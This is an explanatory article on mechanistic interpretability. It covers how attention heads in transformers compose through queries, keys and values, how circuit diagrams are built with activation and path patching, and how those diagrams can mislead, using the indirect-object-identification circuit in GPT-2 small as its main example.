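# Diagrams of how attention heads influence one another: how to build them and when they mislead

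## Attention heads and the three ways one can influence another

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It carries information from earlier words of a text to later ones. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12. Heads in later layers take the output of heads in earlier layers as input, so even simple-looking behaviour can depend on a chain of several heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such computations, often summarise their findings in a diagram with heads as nodes and influences as arrows.

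A much-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traces most of the model's success on it to 26 heads. To read the paper's diagram, one has to know what a head computes, because an arrow can enter a head at its queries, keys or values and means something different in each case.

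### The residual stream

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The starting vector is the sum of one vector for the token's identity and one for its position. Every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At position i, partway through the model, it is simply

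x_i = token embedding + position embedding + outputs of all earlier heads at i + outputs of all earlier MLPs at i

Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately, so only the heads move information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token.

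Because every component only adds to the stream, one can split the stream back into separate contributions and examine what a later head does with each. Interpretability researchers say that a head "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector. A head in GPT-2 small works in only 64 dimensions at a time out of the stream's 768, so two heads can write in directions that do not overlap, and a later head may pick up one's output but not the other's. Information stays in the stream unless some component cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

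### What a head computes

At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The head writes to a destination position q using information from source positions k, which include q and every position before it. The attention score for each pair is the dot product of the query at q and the key at k. Softmax turns the scores for all the source positions into positive weights that sum to 1, and the table of these weights is the attention pattern, called P here (most papers write A). The head then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the stream at q.

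Elhage and colleagues fold the four matrices into two:

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

P_qk = softmax, over all k, of score(q, k)

output at q = Σ_k P_qk W_OV x_k, where W_OV = W_O W_V

(GPT-2 also divides the scores by a constant, which one can absorb into W_QK. Wang and colleagues write the first product as W_Q W_Kᵀ because they lay their matrices out the other way round.)

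The QK matrix determines where a head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and layer normalisation is set aside, the second run is linear because the only nonlinearity was in computing where to attend. The logits are then a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens. GPT-2 small also has MLPs, which are nonlinear, so there the argument covers only the routes that run directly from head to head.

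### Queries, keys and values as points of entry

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives the usual definition of how an earlier head influences a later one: the later head's query, key or value matrix "reads in a subspace affected by a previous head". In Q-composition, the earlier head's output at the destination position changes the later head's query there, and so changes what that position attends to. In K-composition, the earlier head's output at a source position changes the key there, and so changes which destinations attend to that source. In V-composition, the earlier head's output at a source position changes the value there, so the later head moves different information but attends to the same positions.

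The IOI task shows a practical use of these distinctions. The heads that copy "Mary" to the output act at the last token, "to". To find what steers these heads, Wang and colleagues looked at their queries at "to". They set aside the values because the heads appeared simply to copy the name they attended to. They also set aside the keys, because they reasoned that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much about the task.

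How Q- and K-composition work is easiest to see by expanding the attention score. Suppose a model has one head in its first layer and no MLPs. At any position i the stream that a second-layer head reads is then x_i = e_i + h_i, where e_i is the embedding (token plus position) and h_i is the first head's output. Putting this into x_qᵀ W_QK x_k and multiplying out gives four terms:

| Term | Name | What it compares |
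|---|---|---|
| e_qᵀ W_QK e_k | token with token | the token at q with the token at k |
| h_qᵀ W_QK e_k | Q-composition | what the first head wrote at q with the token at k |
| e_qᵀ W_QK h_k | K-composition | the token at q with what the first head wrote at k |
| h_qᵀ W_QK h_k | both together | what the first head wrote at q with what it wrote at k |

The K-composition term repays a closer look. The first head's output at k is itself a weighted sum over positions j at or before k, so, marking the first head (1) and the second (2), the term becomes

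Σ_j P(1)_kj · e_qᵀ W_QK(2) W_OV(1) e_j

The score between q and k now depends on a token j, which may be at a position other than q or k. In a first-layer head, the score depends only on the tokens and positions at q and k. The product W_QK(2) W_OV(1) can be computed from the weights alone, and composition scores are attempts to estimate the strength of a connection from the size of this product.

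With 12 heads in the first layer, each stream vector is a sum of 13 parts and each score a sum of 169 terms. For head 9.6 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), one of the heads that copy "Mary", there are 118 parts (the embedding, 108 earlier heads and 9 MLPs) and 13,924 terms. Any readable diagram therefore assumes that a handful of terms make up most of the score. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, gives a reason for some optimism. Each head writes to a small part of a large space, so most heads could work nearly independently. He adds that one has to check this by experiment.

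The terms add up exactly in the score but not in the attention pattern, which the rest of the model receives. Softmax responds only to differences between source positions, so even a large term changes nothing if it raises every score for a given query by the same amount. Once one position has nearly all the attention, raising its score further has almost no effect. Before a head reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales it by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so changing one part slightly alters the scale of all the others. Taylor regards both operations as close enough to linear for the expansion to be useful. That seems too optimistic for softmax, because the heads one most wants to explain often put nearly all their attention on a single position.

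Later work keeps the expansion but applies it to features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent something recognisable, instead of to the outputs of whole heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between these features.

### Virtual attention heads

V-composition has a simpler structure. The second head's output at q is Σ_k P(2)_qk W_OV(2) x_k. Keep only the part of x_k that the first head wrote, and this becomes

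Σ_j [P(2) P(1)]_qj · W_OV(2) W_OV(1) e_j

The combined effect of the two heads has the same form as the output of a single head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for instance, the virtual head attends two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause and another that finds the previous clause could together fetch the subject of the previous clause.

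*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that plainly depends on this. The model has six layers, with one head per layer, and finds paths through trees. The prompt lists each branch of the tree as a pair of tokens, parent A and then child B. The head in the first layer copies A to B's position. Later heads, which the paper calls deduction heads, complete the pattern A B ... B with A by matching B to the earlier B and retrieving the A that was copied there. By the definitions above, the copied A enters through the value. To climb a second level, the next layer's head has to match the node just found, so that connection enters through the query. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height,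 the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps, as this account predicts.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each pair is a possible virtual head, and longer chains are even more numerous, though they may not all matter. Elhage and colleagues measured the combined effect of all virtual heads in a two-layer model by fixing the attention patterns and cutting off every path through two heads. The effect on the model's predictions was small, but they suspected it would be larger in bigger models.

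No such product exists for Q- and K-composition. The earlier head's output enters the later head's softmax and sets the weights with which the later head moves other information, and the later head need not pass on anything the earlier head wrote. A single head could not replace the pair, because a single head's score depends on two positions, while the pair's score also depends on a third, as the expansion showed. If the later head's attention pattern is frozen, V-composition can still be written as a product of matrices, but the effects of Q- and K-composition become part of the fixed attention weights and can no longer be seen separately.

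### The induction head

The standard example of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. After A B ... A, it raises the probability of B. This behavior requires two heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer attends from every position to the token just before it. At B's position, it therefore attends to A and writes a copy of A into the residual stream, in directions that B's own embedding does not use. B's position now holds both the token B and a record that A came before it.

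Further on, A occurs a second time. The later head forms its query there from the token A. Its key matrix picks up the record that the earlier head wrote, so the key at B's position contains A. Query and key match, and the later head attends from the second A to B. In the expansion this is the K-composition term, e_qᵀ W_QK(2) W_OV(1) e_j, with the second A at q, B at k and the first A at j. The term is large whenever the tokens at q and j are the same, provided that the product of the two matrices behaves roughly like the identity. The later head's value matrix, meanwhile, picks up the token B. Its OV matrix copies B to the current position and B's logit rises. As a diagram, this is two nodes and one arrow:

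previous-token head → key of the induction head

The A that travels along the arrow never reaches the output. Its only effect is to make the later head attend to B.

Nothing in a one-layer model can do what the earlier head does, because the key at B's position would contain only B and its position. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues that a single layer cannot implement induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports experimental evidence for the same point. Models with two or more layers go through an abrupt change early in training, when induction heads form and the models become much better at using earlier text. Ordinary one-layer models do not go through this change, but they did once Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could implement induction.

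There is good evidence that small trained models use this mechanism. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others does not help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weight matrices that should match a token with itself, and those that should copy it, also had the expected properties. The main connection was K-composition with a previous-token head, although a corrected version of the figure later showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

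Q-composition can produce the same behaviour. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two versions. In the Q-composition version, the earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position into the stream at the second A. The later head uses this position in its query, shifted forward by one, to attend to B. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, where it is possible because the model adds position vectors to the stream. The later head's attention pattern looks alike in both versions, so a researcher who sees only that pattern cannot tell whether to draw the arrow into the key or into the query. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, and a head can meet that definition through either mechanism.

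The IOI sentence contains an induction pattern of its own, with "John" as A and "went" as B. Wang and colleagues found induction heads that attend from the second "John" to "went" with the help of previous-token heads. Predicting "went" again would be useless there. Later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" has already occurred and as a pointer to where. A diagram of the circuit therefore has the familiar arrow from previous-token heads to induction heads, but also arrows from the induction heads to these later heads, which the usual description of induction heads would not suggest.

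### Circuits, logit differences and patching

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that is responsible for one behaviour. Different models may do the same task with different circuits. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on a simplified IOI task with six names and a fixed template. In a model with two layers of one head each, the first head influenced the second mainly through its queries and keys. But a model with two heads in a single layer, where heads cannot compose, also solved the task perfectly. One head added up both names, and the other contributed the difference between the right name and the wrong one. Adhikari trained on all 60 possible sequences, so this result is only weak evidence about natural sentences. But it shows that a model's success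 at IOI is not enough to justify drawing arrows between its heads in a diagram.

Testing whether an arrow exists requires a measure of the behaviour. For IOI, this is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference in GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and that the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

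Activation patching then tests whether a component matters. Brinkmann and colleagues describe running the model on one prompt, storing a component's output, and substituting it for that component's output during a run on a different prompt. The change in logit difference measures the effect. For the induction head, one could run the model on C B ... A, store the previous-token head's output at B's position, and insert it into a run on A B ... A. The key there would then contain C, so it would no longer match the query A, and the logit of B should fall. But the inserted output reaches every later component that reads the stream at that position, and any of them might have caused the fall. The experiment shows that the previous-token head matters, but not whether it matters through the induction head's key. Wang and colleagues devised path patching for this reason. It changes the head's output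 only along chosen routes.

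## Choosing the nodes, the edges and the comparison prompts

Before patching anything, a researcher has to decide what the arrows may connect, which prompts to compare and how to score the output. Each decision can add or remove arrows even if the model stays the same. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine common to several circuit studies. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, divide the model into a graph, and then start patching. They repeat this with a slightly different dataset or graph until the explanation satisfies them, so a published diagram may reflect choices they adjusted after seeing earlier results.

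### The task as a set of prompts

One sentence is not enough, because a head that responds to it might be reacting to a word such as "store" and have nothing to do with the task. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped, so the answer's position varies. Every inserted word is one token long, which keeps prompts from the same template aligned token by token.

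In their notation, IO is the indirect object ("Mary"), S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject ("John"), and END is the last token ("to"). A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but that probability is only 49%. The wrong name gets very little, so about half the probability goes to words that are neither name. The IOI circuit addresses only why the model favors "Mary" over "John", not why it predicts a name at all.

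The choice of words in the prompts can change a diagram even when the task stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task (after A B C D ... A B C, predict D) with tokens drawn from bands of common or rare words. They ran ACDC, the automated edge-removal method of Conmy and colleagues, on five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated runs within one band. Edges found on one band also helped on the others, and the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. So if a new list of names gave a different IOI diagram, that would not by itself show that the model handles those names differently.

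### Nodes

A node can be a whole head or a head at one token position. The example sentence has 14 tokens, so GPT-2 small's 144 heads give 2,016 (head, position) pairs. Wang and colleagues used pairs, which makes their result look sparser. Their 26 heads are 18% of all heads but, by their count, only 1.1% of the pairs.

If nodes are specific to a position, that position must play the same role in every prompt. In the IOI templates, one can always identify S2, wherever it falls. Ordinary text has no such labels, although some recent methods still estimate edges by position. Using one node per head avoids this problem but merges everything the head does. If a head does one job at "went" and another at "to", the arrows for both jobs connect to the same node, and a reader may trace a path through it that no information takes.

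The other decision is whether to include the MLPs, which affects which connections count as direct. Wang and colleagues reasonably left them out of the diagram because only heads move information between tokens. The MLPs still run during the experiments, and an influence that passes from one head through an MLP to another head counts as a direct connection. Conmy and colleagues include MLPs as nodes, so in their graph the same influence is two arrows with an MLP in between.

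The MLPs left out of the diagram also affect the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced the first layer's MLP output with an average, the logit difference changed sign. Doing this to any other single MLP had little effect, but doing it to all the others at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The arrows between heads therefore show how information moves while the MLPs work normally, but not what the MLPs contribute.

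### Edges

A diagram can connect two heads with a single arrow, or with three that enter the later head's query, key and value separately. With a single arrow from a previous-token head to an induction head, the reader cannot tell whether the earlier head affects where the later one attends or what it copies. Using three arrows makes this clear but requires three times as many tests.

The full graph for GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: the embedding, 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the logits. This graph is still in use; *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges from it. The number of edges is found by adding up how many nodes each input can read. Each input of a head in layer l (counted from zero) can read the embedding and the 13 components of every earlier layer, or 1 + 13l nodes. An MLP runs after the 12 heads in its layer and can read them too, so its input can read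 13 + 13l nodes. Each layer has 36 head inputs (three for each of 12 heads) and one MLP input.

Head inputs: 36 × Σ (1 + 13l) for l = 0 to 11 = 36 × 870 = 31,320

MLP inputs: Σ (13 + 13l) for l = 0 to 11 = 1,014

Logits: 1 + 144 + 12 = 157

Total: 32,491

Most papers round this edge count to 32,000. Using one arrow per pair of components would give 11,611 edges, and using a separate edge for every token of the example sentence would give about 450,000. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit when they express it in this graph, so any version that fits on a page has merged or dropped most of them.

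### Comparison prompts

Patching a head h in effect adds h(x′) − h(x) to what later components read, where h(x) is its output on the original prompt and h(x′) its output on the counterfactual prompt. If the two outputs are equal, the patch does nothing, however much the model depends on h. The diagram therefore doesn't show anything the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses components that identify the answer as a country.

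For the IOI sentence, four counterfactuals illustrate the range:

| Counterfactual prompt | Shared with the original | What can appear in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | the grammar, and where names stand | which names occur, that one is repeated, and where it first stood |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | everything before the third name, and the fact that a name is repeated | which name is repeated, and where it first stood |
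| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | both names, and which one is repeated | where the repeated name first stood |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | where the repeated name first stood | which names occur |

Wang and colleagues used the first kind, with three unrelated random names, for the experiments that built their diagram. These prompts, usually called ABC prompts, can reveal a component that detects repetition, because it behaves differently on them, but not one that only registers that "gave a drink to" calls for a recipient, because its behavior stays the same.

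The second row swaps in the other name at S2. Both prompts now repeat a name, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of repetition itself. The swap also rules out some individual arrows. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so everything it computes before S2 is identical in the two runs. A previous-token head therefore writes the same thing at "went" both times, and the arrow from it into the induction head's key cannot appear. Wang and colleagues did find that arrow using ABC prompts.

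Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison prompt matters. They ran GPT-2 small on the counterfactual prompt, restored one head's original output at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced S2 with the other name, they found one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output. When they corrupted S1 and IO, nearly every variant of the method found all three. The heads they found with the S2 swap all belonged to the published circuit, so that swap caused them to miss heads but not to pick out wrong ones.

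A broad counterfactual has a different drawback in that it mixes several signals. Wang and colleagues used narrower prompts to separate two of them. Four heads steer the copying heads away from "John", and they could do so by passing on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. Patching these four heads from prompts with new names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Patching them from prompts with the first two names in reverse order lowered it to −0.99. Position matters more than name here, though both contribute, and patching from an ABC prompt alone would have measured only their combined effect. This case fits Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to use narrow contrasts while exploring and a wide set of prompts when checking a finished circuit.

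Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens instead of writing a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda advise against this when a matching sentence exists. On normal prompts, the three copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on IO. With noise at S2, they put 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1, which suggests that the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

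### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation means replacing an output to see what the model loses without it. The replacement can be zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

Zero ablation deletes everything a head writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Later components may depend on that constant part, so removing it can change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected that this was why.

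Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, so it deletes only what varies within that set. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the signal that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts instead, which removes that signal. They also averaged within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

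Resample ablation substitutes the output from one particular counterfactual prompt. The model really produces this value, whereas zeros and averages may be unlike anything later components normally receive. But resample ablation adds information as well as removing it. When Wang and colleagues patched the four steering heads from prompts with the other name at S2, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one. That drop overstates how much the logit difference would fall if the heads output nothing. ABC prompts reduce the problem because the inserted information points to neither "Mary" nor "John".

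Conmy and colleagues tested whether the choice of replacement values affects which edges an automated search, ACDC, finds. They scored the search by how well it separates the edges of the published IOI circuit from all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. ACDC scored 0.869 with counterfactual values and 0.539 with zeros. This test is not neutral, because Wang and colleagues had used counterfactual values to find the reference circuit. A gradient-based method in the same comparison scored 0.79 with either choice. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is known, ACDC did poorly with counterfactual values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. Resampling from a well-matched prompt is the better default for a language model, but these results do not show that it is always the most accurate. The same choice affects how faithful a finished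 circuit appears.

### Measuring the output

Besides the logit difference, logit(IO) − logit(S), two measures are in common use:

Probability = P(IO)

KL divergence = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / p′(t)], over all tokens t

In the last line p is the unmodified model's distribution over next tokens and p′ the patched model's.

The logit difference cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a head that makes all names more likely. That head would look important if one measured P(IO). The logit difference is also nearly additive, because each component adds its share to the final stream and layer normalisation is the only nonlinear step between that stream and the logits. Probability is not additive. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

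Probability can also miss heads that lower it, because it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that consistently push against the right name. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by patching outputs from the original IOI prompts into runs on ABC prompts, where the original answer has a probability of only 0.0005. That probability could hardly fall further, so measuring it revealed neither head, whereas the logit difference still had room to fall. Patching in the other direction, from ABC prompts into IOI prompts, should reduce this problem because the right name starts at a probability of 0.49.

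A weakness of the logit difference is that it doesn't show which name's logit changed. A patch that merely damages the model tends to bring the two logits closer together, which on an IOI prompt looks like the loss of something useful. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake.

KL divergence reflects any change in the prediction, including changes among non-name words, which receive about half the probability in this task. It can be computed without a list of right and wrong answers. But it is never negative, so patching a single edge in the full model shows how large the edge's effect is, not whether the edge helped or hurt.

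Researchers disagree about whether to measure effects with the logit difference or KL divergence. Heimersheim and Nanda and Zhang and Nanda favour the logit difference, while Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence, with which ACDC scored 0.869 on the IOI circuit against 0.589 with the logit difference. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how they use the numbers. Zhang and Nanda flag a head if its effect is large in either direction. ACDC, when it maximises the logit difference, discards any edge whose removal does not hurt, and so discards the heads that lower the logit difference. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a version of ACDC that kept edges with large effects in either direction did even worse. The gradient-based method scored higher with the logit difference (0.836) than with KL divergence (0.789). For single arrows in the IOI diagram, the logit difference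 is easier to interpret because it has a sign and compares the two names. KL divergence is better for testing whether a whole circuit reproduces the model's output.

The table compares the choices Wang and colleagues made for the IOI task with Khadka's. Both sets of choices lead to a circuit for the same behaviour in the same model, but the arrows mean different things in the two circuits.

| Decision | Wang and colleagues | Khadka |
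|---|---|---|
| Nodes | heads at token positions, MLPs left out | whole heads, MLPs, embedding and logits |
| Edges | from a head to a later head's query, key or value, or to the logits, including routes through MLPs | from every component to every later input, 32,491 in all |
| Original prompts | 15 templates, each with both name orders | four sentence variants, 20 prompt pairs for each |
| Counterfactual prompts | three unrelated names (ABC) | one name changed so that the answer changes |
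| Replacement when testing an edge | the sender's output on the matching ABC prompt | the sender's output on the counterfactual prompt |
| Replacement outside the finished circuit | average over ABC prompts from the same template | the output on the counterfactual prompt |
| Measure | mean logit difference | KL divergence, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the graph with every edge cut |

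## Measuring connections by path patching, from the output backwards

Wang and colleagues built the IOI diagram with path patching. They started at the logits, found the heads that act on them directly, then looked for the heads that feed into those, and so on back through the model. *APP* (2025), a paper on a faster variant, describes path patching as one of the most widely used ways of finding circuits.

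### The four passes

Suppose we want to know whether head 7.3 influences head 9.9's query at "to", the last token of the IOI sentence. Head 7.3 is the sender, and head 9.9's query is the receiver. The original prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the counterfactual is the matching ABC prompt, which uses three unrelated names.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record every head's output.
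2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the output of 7.3.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but give 7.3 its output from pass 2 and hold every other head at its output from pass 1. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Save the query that 9.9 would form from the resulting stream.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, with 7.3 back to normal. Give 9.9 the saved query, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

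The effect of the arrow is the logit difference in pass 4 minus the logit difference in pass 1. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts. In Appendix B, they describe the same procedure in five steps, merging the two recording passes into one step and splitting pass 3 into three.

In symbols, let s be the original stream at "to" just before layer 9, let h(x) and h(x′) be the output of 7.3 on the original and counterfactual prompts, and let m be the resulting change in the outputs of the MLPs in between. The saved query is

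q′ = W_Q · LN(s + h(x′) − h(x) + m)

where LN is layer normalisation. No term for other heads appears, because pass 3 holds them fixed. Without this, 7.3 could also reach 9.9 by a detour, since the heads in layer 8 read the stream after 7.3 has written to it. (Detours through MLPs stay open, which is why m is there.)

Pass 4 is just as important because it puts the original output of 7.3 back into the stream, so the altered query of 9.9 is the only thing carried over from the counterfactual prompt. Any change in the logit difference must therefore have come through that query. If the receiver is the final stream itself, pass 4 is unnecessary because pass 3 already produces the logits needed.

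### Direct and indirect effects

Activation patching measures a head's total effect on the output. The head's direct effect on a receiver is the part that reaches it without passing through another head, and the rest is indirect. Whether an effect is direct therefore depends on the receiver. For example, head 7.3 may affect the query of head 9.9 directly and, through that query, affect the logits indirectly. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total because softmax and layer normalisation are nonlinear.

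Head 7.3 is one of the four steering heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of these heads, the model's preference between the two names reversed, but none of the four had a large direct effect on the logits. Someone who drew arrows to the output from activation patching alone would draw one from each of these heads, even though little of their effect takes that direct path.

The number from pass 4 combines how much the sender changes the receiver's input with how much the answer depends on that input. A score near zero can therefore mean a weak connection into an important head or a strong connection into a head that is irrelevant to the task. Starting at the output reduces this ambiguity because the receivers at every later stage are heads already found to affect the answer.

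Searching backwards also saves a lot of computation. Testing queries, keys and values separately for all 9,504 pairs of heads would take 28,512 tests, each with two passes on every pair of prompts. The searches described below take about 700 tests, because Wang and colleagues treated all the heads of one kind as a single receiver. But a backward search finds only heads connected to something it has already found. If it misses a head at one stage, it may never test that head's inputs.

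### The heads that write the answer

The first receiver was the final stream at "to". Patching the direct route from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads help the model choose "Mary". Patching the route from 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so these two heads make the model less likely to choose "Mary".

Patching does not show what a head does, so Wang and colleagues followed each search with other experiments on the heads it found. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mostly to IO. The more one of them attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name token after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that token. For all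 three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they write the negative of what a name mover would. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, they pass the same copying test 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

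### The heads that steer the name movers

A name mover copies whatever name it attends to, so the next step is to explain why it attends to "Mary". Wang and colleagues patched the routes from every earlier head into the name movers' queries at "to". Patching the routes from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 caused a significant drop. When they patched all four at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these four "S-inhibition heads" because the heads normally keep attention away from S, the subject.

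Wang and colleagues did not trace the name movers' values or keys. The copying test is good evidence for leaving out the values, as a first approximation. The case for leaving out the keys is weaker because it relies on "Mary" coming early in the sentence, so it does not extend to S2, the second "John". By then the model could already have detected the repetition, and the key there could carry information that makes the name movers attend less to that token. They report no test of this route, so the missing arrow in their diagram is not evidence that the connection is absent.

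The S-inhibition heads act at "to" but put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2. Their output depends on the position of the first "John", though they do not attend to that position directly. Some earlier head must have moved the information to S2.

### The heads that find the repeated name

For the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues tested the query, key and value inputs. No head had a significant direct effect through the queries. The values mattered most, and four heads at S2 acted through them. Two of these, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to S1, the first "John", and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to the token after S1 ("went" in the example), as an induction head would.

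Both kinds of head attend to S1 or the token next to it, so either could supply S1's position. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves.

Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1, but also to the tokens in between. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to the token after S1, though 5.8 does so with a weight below 0.1. Wang and colleagues called these "fuzzy" duplicate-token and induction heads and included them in the circuit. They suggest that the three heads strengthen the position information by drawing the S-inhibition heads' attention to S2. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 also had an effect through the keys, apparently in the opposite direction to their effect through the values, so a single arrow from 3.0 to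 the S-inhibition heads would combine two influences that partly cancel.

To find the previous-token heads, Wang and colleagues patched paths into the induction heads' keys at "went". Two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, had sizeable effects, and both attend mainly to the previous token. They also tested the other possible route, through the induction heads' queries at S2, but found no significant effect. For this task, the path patching results support the mechanism that works through keys.

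The names of these heads also fit their behaviour on text unrelated to IOI. Wang and colleagues gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 in the same order. Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test.

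### How large the effects are, and where the search stopped

Wang and colleagues plotted the effect of each arrow as a coloured cell in a heatmap. In the text, they describe the effects as large or significant but give no number for any single head. They give numbers for groups of heads, from a different experiment. They first reduced the model to the circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages, then removed a group of heads in the same way. The last column of the table shows the logit difference that remained.

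| Senders | Receiver input | Other inputs of the same receiver | Logit difference without the senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | logits at "to" | none | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 | logits at "to" | none | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | name movers' queries at "to" | values and keys not traced | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 and fuzzy 0.10 | S-inhibition heads' values at S2 (keys for 0.10) | queries had no significant effect | 0.60 |
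| Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 and fuzzy 5.8, 5.9 | S-inhibition heads' values at S2 (keys for 5.8 and 5.9) | queries had no significant effect | 0.97 |
| Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | induction heads' keys at the token after S1 | queries had no significant effect; no test of values reported | 1.31 |

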